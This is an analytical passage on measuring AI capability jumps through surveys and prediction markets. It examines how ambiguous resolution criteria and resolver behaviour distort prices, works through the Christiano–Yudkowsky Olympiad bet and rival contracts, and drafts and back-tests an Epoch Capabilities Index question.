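Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, initially defended presenting the answers as probabilities but agreed to add that they concerned the "best matching" scenario. After further discussion, the institute changed the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Murphy and his colleague Ezra Karger still defended asking experts to predict the panel's vote, because the later vote lets the institute check the forecasts and reward accurate ones. If it asked only about progress itself, respondents in 2030 could disagree about who had been right.

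Karger gave the example of Bob, who will insist that progress was rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict the panel's vote can separate his own fixed opinion from his knowledge of what other experts will think. titotal replied that a single answer cannot separate the two. A forecast of 50% could come from someone who is unsure about AI but trusts the panel, or from someone who expects the panel to vote at random.

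Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted that it did not invalidate the rest of the report, but considered the question important because only a few of the 18 questions covered AI progress broadly. The error is a poor reason to dismiss the survey, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to quote the 23% as the chance of rapid progress.

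Bouchard also objects that the slow scenario already assumes a great deal of progress, which could make respondents treat an ambitious future as the minimum. When Bouchard wrote, Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The scenario's programming progress now looks modest, since METR's longest time horizon passed eight hours in early 2026, though METR's tasks may be tidier than freelance jobs. That measure does not cover robots, so one respondent could reasonably find the scenario out of date while another finds it optimistic.

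More fundamentally, the scenarios can't show whether a jump occurred, because they describe where AI will be in 2030 and not how it got there. Steady progress could end in the rapid scenario, and a jump followed by stagnation could end in the slow one. The panel would need a separate question about the path, such as whether any advance put AI at least a year ahead of what the panel had predicted.

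titotal recommends asking respondents directly how likely each scenario is, and then asking how the panel will vote. The institute could score the second answer and use the first to learn what experts believe. The same pair of questions would work for a jump, at the cost of a longer survey.

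## How unclear criteria change prices and outcomes

LEAP's respondents had to combine their beliefs about AI with a guess about a future panel. Traders do the same whenever they are unsure how a resolver will read the criteria, so the price reflects their beliefs about both the event and the resolver. In a simple model, this effect can more than double the price of a rare event.

### One belief, four prices

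Suppose traders agree that a question about an AI jump has a 10% chance of ending in a clear YES and a 75% chance of ending in a clear NO. In the remaining 15% of cases, careful readers would disagree about the answer. If a YES contract pays $1, its fair price in dollars is

price = P(clear YES) + P(unclear case) × P(resolved YES if unclear).

Only the last term depends on the resolver. It is 0 for a strict resolver who answers NO in every unclear case and 1 for a lenient one who answers YES in all of them.

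Annulment needs a separate calculation because traders get their stakes back. A trader who pays π for a contract gains 1 − π in 10% of cases, loses π in 75%, and breaks even in the other 15%. Her expected profit is zero when 0.10(1 − π) = 0.75π, so the fair price is 0.10/0.85, or about 11.8 cents.

| Treatment of unclear cases | Price | Chance that a YES reflects a clear jump |
|---|---|---|
| Always NO | 10 cents | 100% |
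| Annulment | 11.8 cents | 100% |
| YES half the time | 17.5 cents | 57% |
| Always YES | 25 cents | 40% |

The traders' belief about AI is the same in every row. A journalist who reads the 25-cent price as a 25% chance of a jump overstates the chance of a clear one by a factor of 2.5, even though the traders have made no mistake. If she instead sees a price of 17.5 cents and knows that 15% of cases are unclear, but doesn't know how the resolver would rule on them, the chance of a clear jump could be anywhere from 2.5% to 17.5%.

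Ambiguity matters less for likely events. With a 60% chance of a clear YES and the same 15% of unclear cases, the strict and lenient prices would be 60 and 75 cents, a ratio of only 1.25.

The share of unclear cases can also grow as the deadline approaches. In the first section's example, a company announces an impressive model in December and postpones its release to February. If every trader knows these facts on 31 December and considers them disputable, no clear outcome remains possible. The price is then the chance that the resolver will say YES.

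A clarification can move money between traders at any stage. Suppose traders expect half of the unclear cases to resolve YES, and the resolver then announces that all of them will resolve NO. The price falls from 17.5 to 10 cents without any new information about AI. Someone holding 1,000 YES contracts loses $75, and the traders on the other side gain it.

### Who decides on each platform

Metaculus moderators review a question before it opens, and administrators resolve it later unless the criteria name a Resolution Council. If whoever resolves the question annuls every unclear case, the best forecast in the example is 11.8%, the same as the market price under annulment, because annulled cases don't count.

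On Manifold, a market's creator usually chooses the outcome, which can be YES, NO, a percentage or N/A. Choosing N/A returns everyone's play money as if they had never traded. Resolving every unclear case to 50% gives the same 17.5-cent price as deciding each one by coin toss. Manifold adds AI-written summaries of creators' comments to the market description, where later traders can read them.

Kalshi leaves the decision on how a market resolves to a staff member, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Its rules for a market on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience relied on the number published by a major news source. The New York Times printed a figure minutes after the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first figure, so traders who had predicted the true audience lost. The market resolved incorrectly even though Kalshi had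 followed the letter of its rule.

Polymarket has the most elaborate procedure for settling markets. Each market has a written rule, which often names the sources used to settle it. Once the outcome is known or the deadline has passed, a proposer reports a result to UMA, a blockchain system that accepts a claim unless somebody challenges it. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) notes that any participant can dispute the result.

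The proposer must put down a deposit, and the challenge period lasts between two hours and two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). The result stands unless someone objects, in which case holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on the answer over the next 48 to 96 hours. They submit hidden votes and reveal them later, which makes it harder to copy one another. A disputed result can therefore take up to six days to settle after the first report.

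Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) describes such financial incentives as the way to get honest votes, but they reward voting with the majority. A voter who thinks YES is the correct reading but sees an 80% chance that most others will vote NO is more likely to keep her tokens by voting NO.

Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why the system usually works anyway. The true answer is the easiest one for strangers to coordinate on, and UMA's tokens lose value if people stop trusting the votes. Both reasons are weaker in an unclear case, where voters may have no obvious true answer.

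The votes are also unevenly distributed. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) reports that large token holders can influence resolutions. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten claims that one person controls about 25% of the votes. The claim is second-hand, but if true, this person could win any vote with just over a third of the remaining votes.

Polymarket's staff can publish a clarification during a dispute. It is formally only a recommendation, but voters almost always follow it because each expects the others to do so. A market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States shows how this can go wrong. Voters had already decided that an apparent agreement in February 2025 did not count. In March, a group of YES holders tried again to get the market resolved YES while Polymarket's staff were out of the office.

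The vote was moving towards YES when, with two minutes left, a Polymarket employee announced that the answer should be NO. Voters didn't have time to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to YES, and the final vote was 99% for YES. Astral Codex Ten describes this as the only outright failure among the disputed resolutions it discusses. The others involved rules that people could honestly read in different ways.

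A contract can be hard to resolve even when nobody disputes the facts, if its options don't cover what happened. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* describes a Polymarket contract on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship in which only one option could resolve as true, but Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners. A contract on which company has the best AI model would have the same problem if two models tied.

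### The bet behind the Olympiad market

The best-documented example of such difficulties in an AI market concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition in which secondary-school students have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six very hard problems. Manifold hosted a market on whether an AI would win gold by the end of 2025. The market grew out of a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects much more abrupt progress than Christiano does.

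In November 2021, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at one of the next four International Mathematical Olympiads, while Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. They bet intellectual credit, measured by comparing the probabilities each had given to the actual outcome. Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8), or one bit, if an AI won gold, and Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit, if none did.

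Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. He also warned that the bet would reveal little about extrapolating trends, because AI performance at the Olympiad had almost no trend to extrapolate. Without a baseline trend, the market could measure whether the result surprised forecasters, but not how many months ahead of trend it was.

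Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve YES if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Needing only one man's agreement makes YES more likely in an unclear case. If each independently had a 50% chance of accepting a disputed result, the chance that at least one would accept it is 75%. In the earlier model, this would raise the price from 17.5 to about 21 cents.

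The description also contained two deadlines. Christiano had written about an AI "built before the IMO", while Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. An AI built in October that solved the July problems might meet the second deadline but not the first. The creator later changed the title from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025" and, at Christiano's prompting, removed 2022 from the qualifying years.

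The table shows the price changes on record.

| Date | Event | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | One trader bets against a gold medal | Falls from 58% to 40% |
| July 2024 | An online article, later retracted, reports silver-medal performance by Google DeepMind | Rises by 20 points |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind announces the silver-medal result | Rises by 30 points |
| Early 2025 | Traders argue about whether old problems count | About 82% |
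| 12 July 2025 | The contest is about to begin | 45% |
| 19 July 2025 | OpenAI announces a gold-medal score | Reaches 93% |

Even after the early fall to 40%, the price was far above both men's forecasts. The trader who caused that fall thought the bet was a bargain but complained that it would lock up the money for years. Long deadlines are therefore another reason not to treat a price as a careful average of beliefs.

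### How the traders argued over the wording

In early 2025, a trader called AdamK suggested testing OpenAI's newest reasoning models on the 2024 Olympiad. He thought the market could resolve YES at once if a model that had never seen the problems won gold within the time limit. Another trader, Eric Neyman, replied that the AI had to exist before the contest it entered, and spent 10,000 units of play money on NO. Someone else spent 5,000 on YES.

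The text gave some support to both readings. It listed the 2024 Olympiad as a qualifying contest but also included the phrase "built before the IMO". Another trader worried that Christiano or Yudkowsky might concede the bet "in spirit" while denying that its literal conditions had been met. A stricter Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, avoided the argument by excluding the 2024 contest and all earlier ones.

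According to Manifold, Christiano settled the question in a comment, saying that he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree. This ruled out one way the market could resolve YES, which some traders had been counting on. The price later fell to 45%, though the clarification may not have been the main reason, since leading models had also done badly at first on that year's American olympiad.

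Before the contest, Christiano published a much longer statement of how he would judge a result:

- The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal mathematical language, but only completely correct solutions would count.
- It had four and a half hours for each day's problems. If a developer kept the running time secret and the system seemed to need a great deal of computation, he would assume that it had exceeded the limit.
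- The developer had to choose its software, settings and computers beforehand. It could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best.
- A company could mark its own solutions if the marking was defensible. If serious doubt remained, Christiano would settle the bet at his own probability that the solutions deserved gold.

These conditions covered far more than the original bet and dealt with objections that others raised later. After the contest, the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that students would also do much better with extra time, outside tools, or a team leader who submitted only the best of several answers (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025).

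Christiano could not remove all the ambiguity, because he was only one of the two judges. If Yudkowsky claimed victory for an attempt made later in 2025, Christiano would disagree but not consider the claim unreasonable. He acknowledged that the market would then probably resolve YES. He would have forecast 10% instead of 8% for a version of the question that counted these later attempts.

### A YES that left the main disagreement open

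On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. OpenAI had not entered the official assessment (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025) and relied on three former medallists to grade the answers. Two days later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced the same score, graded by the Olympiad's own coordinators.

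After OpenAI's announcement, the market's price was 93%. The contest was already over, so much of the remaining doubt must have been about OpenAI's claim and the terms of the bet. One commenter thought the announcement did not yet count under those terms but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Christiano later confirmed that the condition had been met, and Manifold resolved the market YES.

Neither AI solved problem 6, which was the one that mattered under Christiano's own rule for choosing the hardest problem, so the outcome he had considered least likely did not happen. He had said in 2022 that a gold medal without the hardest problems would change his views less. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* therefore describes the bet's result as not "super clear cut". A market that resolves only YES or NO could not record that each man was partly right.

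It is also unclear whether the medal was a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five solved problems had ratings from 5 to 25. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and Google's specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The sixth problem was rated 50, harder than anything an AI had solved.

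Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. With a more typical set, the same models might have missed gold, and the market would have resolved NO even though AI capability was the same. Christiano had already estimated that in 10% to 20% of years, an AI could win gold by solving only the kinds of problems that suit machines.

Epoch AI sees an advance in reliability, since each system submitted one set of answers and made no logical error in five long proofs. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* attaches more importance to the method. OpenAI described its system as a general-purpose language model that worked within the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. Google's 2024 system was more specialised, took longer and scored 28 points. Someone interested in new methods could reasonably call the result a surprise, but the difficulty ratings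 offer little evidence of a large gain in mathematical ability.

### Real-money contracts on the same Olympiad

Polymarket and Kalshi also had contracts on an AI winning Olympiad gold in 2025. The contracts' titles suggested the same event, but their rules relied on outside prizes that had their own conditions.

Under the opening sentence of Polymarket's rule, the market would resolve YES if "any AI" won gold. The rule then listed two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, either of which could show that an AI had won "the challenge/prize". The Google and OpenAI systems had reached a gold-medal score without winning either prize. Traders would therefore expect YES if they relied on the opening sentence and NO if they relied on the named sources.

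In the last trades shown on *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a page on the Polymarket data site Struct, NO cost 99.9 cents. The contract had attracted 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. Traders were almost certain that July's gold-level results would not count.

A likely reason is that the Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest, and neither OpenAI nor Google had done so. Yudkowsky had noticed this requirement in 2021, called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and left it out of his prediction. A private wager described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* explicitly allowed closed systems and named someone to settle disagreements.

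Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the other prize. In about April 2025, YES cost 30 cents. Manifold's market had been at about 82% earlier that year. The gap may reflect Kalshi's stricter conditions rather than greater scepticism about AI among people with real money at stake.

A fourth contract, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), had a different outcome. It required that people outside the developer be able to run the model. Its creator resolved it NO on 29 July, after an independent evaluation found that no public model came close to gold.

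One trader objected, citing a paper in which researchers had obtained a gold-level result from a public model. The market's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints after the solutions were available. He promised to pay YES bettors twice their potential winnings if the same prompts also produced a gold or near-gold result in 2026.

| Contract | Condition that mattered | Result or last known price |
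|---|---|---|
| Manifold, gold by the end of 2025 | Christiano or Yudkowsky accepts the result | YES |
| Manifold, publicly accessible AI | Outsiders can run the model | NO |
| Polymarket | An AI wins one of two named prizes | NO at 99.9 cents |
| Kalshi | Two named organisations verify the result | YES at 30 cents in about April 2025 |

In November 2025, four months after the gold-level results, Polymarket opened a 2026 version, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* (2025). It used the same opening sentence and the same two sources, so anyone who reads its price as the chance that AI can win gold will again be misled.

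A contract that names its source can still resolve incorrectly. Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, with maps from the Institute for the Study of War as the source. A few hours before the resolution, the map falsely showed the town as captured, and Polymarket resolved the contract YES. The institute later called the change "unapproved" and, according to Astral Codex Ten, dismissed an employee. An AI contract that relies on a leaderboard would carry a similar risk if one person could edit the scores.

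The platforms can also disagree when their contracts cover the same simple event. After the 2026 Super Bowl, traders argued about whether Cardi B's dancing on stage counted as a "performance". Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reported that Polymarket decided it did, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds. If traders had known these policies in advance, the model's fair prices would have been 25 cents on Polymarket and 11.8 cents on Kalshi.

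### How common are disputes?

Astral Codex Ten estimates that Polymarket resolves about 1,000 markets a month and Kalshi nearly 5,000. Even a hundred serious disputes a year would affect less than 1% of Polymarket's contracts. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* also describes disputes as rare. But famous cases can't establish how often disputes occur, since people may never hear about an unfair resolution in a small market.

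Counting contracts also gives small markets the same weight as large ones, although a dispute over one large market can affect more money than thousands of small contracts. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He wore jackets that some news organisations called suits and others did not, and UMA's voters changed sides several times before settling on NO.

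A low overall rate is even weaker evidence about AI questions. Sports account for 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and most matches end with an official score that nobody has to interpret. A question about a "significant" AI advance has no such score, so a fair estimate for it would have to come from similar AI questions, including those that platforms annulled.

Studies of accuracy can miss the problem because they usually compare prices with the outcomes that platforms recorded, as Le did with trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Suppose a thousand contracts match the model, with a resolver who answers YES in half of the unclear cases. Traders price them all at 17.5 cents, and 175 resolve YES. The prices look accurate, although only 100 of the contracts ended in a clear jump. This accuracy is evidence that traders can predict resolvers' decisions, which is a different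 skill from predicting AI.

A researcher could learn more from prices between an event and its resolution. *Whether Is Not When* covers every Polymarket trade settled on the blockchain from November 2022 to September 2026. It dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rule, because the official resolution comes later and depends on UMA's procedure. If a price is still well below $1 after such a report, traders may doubt the report or expect a dispute. This method would be hard to apply to a vaguely worded AI question, because the researcher would first have to decide which report satisfies the rule.

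### Can traders price the ambiguity in?

Defenders of prediction markets argue that traders can treat an unclear rule as one more risk. If 5% of cases are unclear and half of them resolve YES, the price will be within 2.5 cents of what it would be under perfectly clear rules. A trader with hundreds of contracts will win some disputes and lose others, so much of the effect cancels out. On this view, a slightly distorted price on an important question is better than a precise price on a trivial one.

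Stricter rules also have drawbacks. Long criteria take time to write and read, and each added condition can make the contract match its title less closely. Kalshi's Oscars rule was clear, but the market still paid out on the wrong number. Astral Codex Ten reports that Polymarket's staff already spend much of their time clarifying rules, but says that anticipating every case is impossible. Many questions worth asking, such as whether current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence, are also among the hardest to resolve.

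Critics reply that disputes are most common where a trustworthy price would be most useful, because a market adds little after an event if everyone agrees on what happened. People who disagree about whether an election was fair or an AI advance was a breakthrough may cite the market as an impartial authority, even though its price depends partly on the resolver's opinion.

Ambiguity also weakens the trading that normally keeps prices consistent. Suppose the Manifold and Kalshi prices had both been in real money at the same time. A trader could have bought YES on Kalshi for 30 cents and NO on Manifold for 18, expecting one of them to pay $1 and leave her an apparently certain profit of 52 cents. But if Kalshi resolved NO because of its sources and Manifold resolved YES, she would lose the full 48 cents. Traders who recognise this risk will not trade on the gap, so readers will continue to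 see two prices for what looks like one event.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* discusses using language models as a middle stage in resolving questions, where they would apply the written rules and leave truly ambiguous cases to people. Language models could also help find gaps in the rules before trading begins. Neither use would settle what a question writer meant by "significant", and a developer's own model would have a conflict of interest in judging that developer's progress.

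The defenders' argument is strong for someone who trades many contracts with few unclear cases, because losses and gains may cancel across the portfolio. It is much weaker for someone who wants to learn the chance of a rare AI jump from a single price. In the original example, unclear cases are more likely than a clear YES, so even a price that accounts for them correctly is a poor estimate of the chance of a jump.

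A platform could make that price easier to interpret by adding a second contract that pays $1 only if the question resolves YES after a formal dispute. If disputes occurred in exactly the unclear cases and half of those resolved YES, this contract would cost 7.5 cents. Subtracting that from the main price of 17.5 cents would give the 10% chance of a clear YES. The second contract would need enough traders to produce a reliable price, and the platform would have to define what counts as a dispute.

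## Drafting and back-testing a complete question

A question writer can remove many unclear cases before anyone trades. The draft question below, which opens on 1 January 2027, is about whether AI capability will jump within twelve months.

**Will a publicly available AI model released in 2027 be at least six months ahead of the earlier trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)?**

- **Measure.** The resolver uses the model's overall score on Epoch AI's public ECI page, not its separate scores for mathematics, software or cybersecurity.
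- **Baseline.** On the opening day, the resolver saves Epoch AI's table and picks out every model released in 2025 or 2026 that had the highest score of any model up to and including its release date. She fits a least-squares straight line to their scores and release dates, publishes the equation and then leaves it alone.
- **Size.** The model's score has to be above the line's value on its release date by at least half of the line's yearly rise.
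- **Readings.** The resolver checks the scores on 31 December 2027 and again 90 days later, on 30 March 2028. A model has to meet the threshold both times, or only the second time if it had no score at the first reading.
- **Revisions.** The resolver uses the scores on display at each reading. If Epoch AI has changed the models that fix the scale, or if the baseline models' scores have moved by more than one point on average, she refits the line to the same models on the new scale.
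- **Unreleased models.** A model's release date is the first day on which members of the public can use it, free or paid, without individual approval. Announcements and restricted previews don't count.
- **Fallback source.** If Epoch AI has published no new scores since 30 September 2027, a person named at the opening recalculates the index with Epoch AI's published method, using the last saved data and new public results.
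- **Missing data.** A model without a score cannot produce a YES. If no model meets the threshold, the question resolves NO, provided that at least five models from the second half of 2027 have scores. With fewer than five, the resolver annuls it.

### Reasons for the clauses

A straight line suits this index because Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive whether it starts from 100 or 140. Under the size clause, a model released on 1 March has to reach the score that the line gives for 1 September. At 16 points a year, the required lead is 8 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 8 points would correspond to a time horizon about three times as long.

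The same lead produces a much larger score gain on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model 8 points above the level at which it would score 50% on both would score about 65% on WeirdML and 84% on ARC-AGI.

The second reading allows for scores that arrive late or change after publication. The newest model in the table that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026 had come out on 13 August, so a model released in late December might have no score by the end of the year. Claude Fable 5's score changed after publication, and GPT-5.5 Pro's rose from 160 in June, when ProPakistani (2026) reported it, to 161.7 in September.

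Larger changes need the revisions clause. Ho and colleagues originally estimated capabilities by least squares, and drew error bars by checking how far a score could move before the fit became 5% worse. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each score. It reports the mean with a 90% interval, and has said it may revisit the scale's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* lets the resolver adjust scores "as deemed appropriate" if their meaning changes, or declare the market ambiguous. Refitting the line to a fixed list of models leaves less to the resolver's judgement.

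The release rule matters because developers now sell one model in several forms. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone with a paid Claude subscription can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Under the draft's rule, only Fable would count.

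Falling back on another company's index would be easier than recalculating, but it could change the answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index twice within about a week in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61 in the first version and 57 to 55 in the second, and that the two tied at 53 in the third.

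Missing scores are a bigger problem for this question than for most, because a true jump makes them more likely. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly everything would have no ECI until someone ran harder tests. Evaluators may also refuse to test a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rule would have exposed the private questions. The draft ignores unscored models because annulling the question whenever a leading model lacks a score would let one developer or evaluator cancel it.

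### Three openings in the past

Epoch AI's September 2026 table lets us check how the draft question would have resolved if it had opened on earlier dates. The figures below come from applying the same rules to each date, using records from the 24 months before it and models from the 12 months after it.

| Opening | Records in baseline | Slope, points a year | Threshold above line | Highest later score | Largest departure from line | Resolution |
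|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 147.5 (o3-pro) | +16.6 (o3-pro) | YES |
| 1 August 2025 | 9 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | −1.8 (GPT-5) | NO |
| 1 January 2026 | 13 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | +0.6 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | NO as of 1 September |

The July 2024 question resolved YES, but its threshold was far too low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released eleven days before the question opened, was already 1.3 points above the threshold, so an equally good model released on 2 July would have resolved the question YES without any progress. Most people would expect a YES for that period anyway, since the first reasoning models came out that September.

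The threshold is low because progress was slow in the year after GPT-4 and because the back-test starts its records with that model. Meta's LLaMA-65B, which scored 109.7, held the table's record for 18 days before GPT-4, but the back-test follows Epoch AI in treating GPT-4 as the first real frontier model in the data. Including LLaMA-65B would raise the slope from 2.3 to 9.3 points a year, though the question would still resolve YES.

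In August 2025 the problem was reversed, because the baseline now contained the steep rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, which raised the fitted slope to 18 points a year. Every later model scored below the trend line, including GPT-5, which was released six days after the question opened. Once a jump enters the baseline, it steepens the trend and makes the next jump harder to detect for up to two years.

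The question opened in January 2026 would still be running. The line reaches 172.2 by 31 December, so a model released that day would need to score about 180. At one point, traders on the Manifold market gave a 14% chance that the year's highest score would be 180 or more, and their median was about 172, almost the same as the line's year-end value. A score above the year-end threshold would meet the size clause whenever the model came out, and a lower score could have been enough earlier in the year, so 14% is roughly a minimum for YES at those prices.

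These results use hindsight. The ECI scale depends on GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, so nobody could have run the first two questions on their opening dates. The back-test also leaves the second reading untested, because it uses a single table. The last two periods overlap by seven months, so the results are closer to two independent trials than three.

### Which answers flip

With the 24-month baseline, halving the threshold to three months lowers the required leads to 0.6, 4.5 and 4.0 points, but the answers remain YES, NO and NO. Shortening the baseline to 12 months changes the slopes considerably.

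| Opening | 12-month slope | Largest departure | Six-month threshold | Three-month threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | 11.5 | +7.6 (o3) | 5.7: YES | 2.9: YES |
| 1 August 2025 | 14.4 | +1.0 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 7.2: NO | 3.6: NO |
| 1 January 2026 | 12.4 | +3.2 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 6.2: NO | 3.1: YES |

Only the January 2026 answer flips, and only when both changes apply. GPT-5.5 Pro then passes the three-month threshold by a tenth of a point.

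The answers for July 2024 are stable, but the size of the greatest lead depends heavily on the baseline. It equals more than seven years of earlier progress on the longer baseline and eight months on the shorter one, which leaves out GPT-4. The o1-preview calculation was just as sensitive to the starting date. This sensitivity is acceptable for a yes-or-no question as long as the result is far from the threshold on both lines.

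The 24-month baseline is still the better default because it uses more records. A 12-month baseline would have had only four, five and seven points in the three tests.

### What a narrow YES is worth

Epoch AI gives o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. In the original version of the July 2024 question, a YES required a score of 130.4 on the model's release date, which is below the whole interval. With a 12-month baseline and a three-month threshold, a YES required 135.5, so the published score is enough but a true score near the bottom of the interval would not be. With the same baseline and a six-month threshold, a YES required 138.4, just above the interval, and the YES comes from later models.

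GPT-5.5 Pro's flip to YES is even less secure. Its interval is about 6 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 points if the errors follow a bell curve. With a margin of only 0.1 points, there is about a 52% chance that its true score is above the threshold, even if the line is exactly right. The line also has errors. An older Epoch AI table listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, compared with 153.1 in September 2026, and using the older score for that one baseline model turns the YES back into a NO.

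Having many candidates makes false positives more likely. Suppose three models have true scores 6 points above the line, and the threshold is 8. Each has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 35%. The second reading catches an error only if new test results have corrected it by then.

A six-month threshold is much safer at the recent pace. For a new record on 23 April 2026, Epoch AI's 90% prediction range reached 4.7 points above its trend, so a lead of 4 points would have been within the normal scatter and a lead of 8 well outside it.

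The draft therefore needs a minimum in points for periods when progress has been slow. The size clause should read "at least half of the line's yearly rise or 5 points, whichever is greater". With this change, July 2024 still resolves YES, a copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet no longer counts, and none of the variations changes an answer. However, the 5-point minimum was chosen with these results in mind, so they are weak evidence that it will work in 2027.

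### Replacing one question with three

Even the amended question treats a lead of 7.9 points as no jump and a lead of 8.1 as a jump. Three linked questions would preserve more of the information:

1. How many points above or below the frozen line will the largest departure be?
2. What will be the slope of a line fitted to the new records of 2027, if there are at least four?
3. What share of nine named judges will say that an AI advance in 2027 put capability at least six months ahead of what they had expected?

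Narrow margins don't matter in the first question, because an error of a few tenths of a point changes the answer by only a few tenths. Forecasters give a range of possible departures, which readers can use to work out the chance of exceeding any threshold. Points are a better unit than months because, when the baseline rises slowly, a modest lead in points can equal many years.

The slope helps distinguish a jump from a trend break. The table gives the back-test answers to the first two questions.

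| Opening | Largest departure | Slope of new records | Slope ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | +16.6 | 14.4 | 6.3 |
| 1 August 2025 | −1.8 | 16.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 January 2026, to 1 September | +0.6 | 18.6 | 1.2 |

In the first period, the lead over the old line was 7.4 points when o1-mini came out and 16.6 points when o3-pro came out nine months later. The growing gap and the steep new slope suggest a trend break as well as an initial jump, which a plain YES would not show. But the ratio of 6.3 is high largely because the baseline was slow, and the slope for 2026 is based on four records set within about four months. Like other slope tests, a test based on a single year's slope can also produce false alarms.

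Some years would have too few new records to calculate a slope. GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, so the resolver would have had to annul a slope question opened just after its release, even though a forecaster might want to know about a long pause after a jump.

The judged question covers advances that barely move the index, such as a leap in one specialised skill. Claude Fable 5.2 shows why a panel of judges could be useful. Hindustan Times reports that it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Yet thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, doesn't expect it to be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and reports that the commentator Ethan Mollick calls it "almost" AGI. Judges could weigh the gain in robotics against the small difference expected elsewhere,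 and the share of votes would record their disagreement.

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, similarly uses a "resolution council", whose best estimate is the answer for several quantities with no official source. But one of its questions is whether there will be "a break in the current trend line" for computing power per dollar, and the list doesn't define a break, so judges would have to invent the definition after forecasters had answered. Asking each judge to record expectations on the opening day, and specifying six months, avoids this.

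Separate forecasts still don't give the chance of combinations of outcomes. Suppose forecasters see a 20% chance of a departure of at least 8 points and a 30% chance that the slope rises by half. The chance of a large departure without the steeper slope could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. A fourth question, about the slope if such a departure occurs, would narrow that range.

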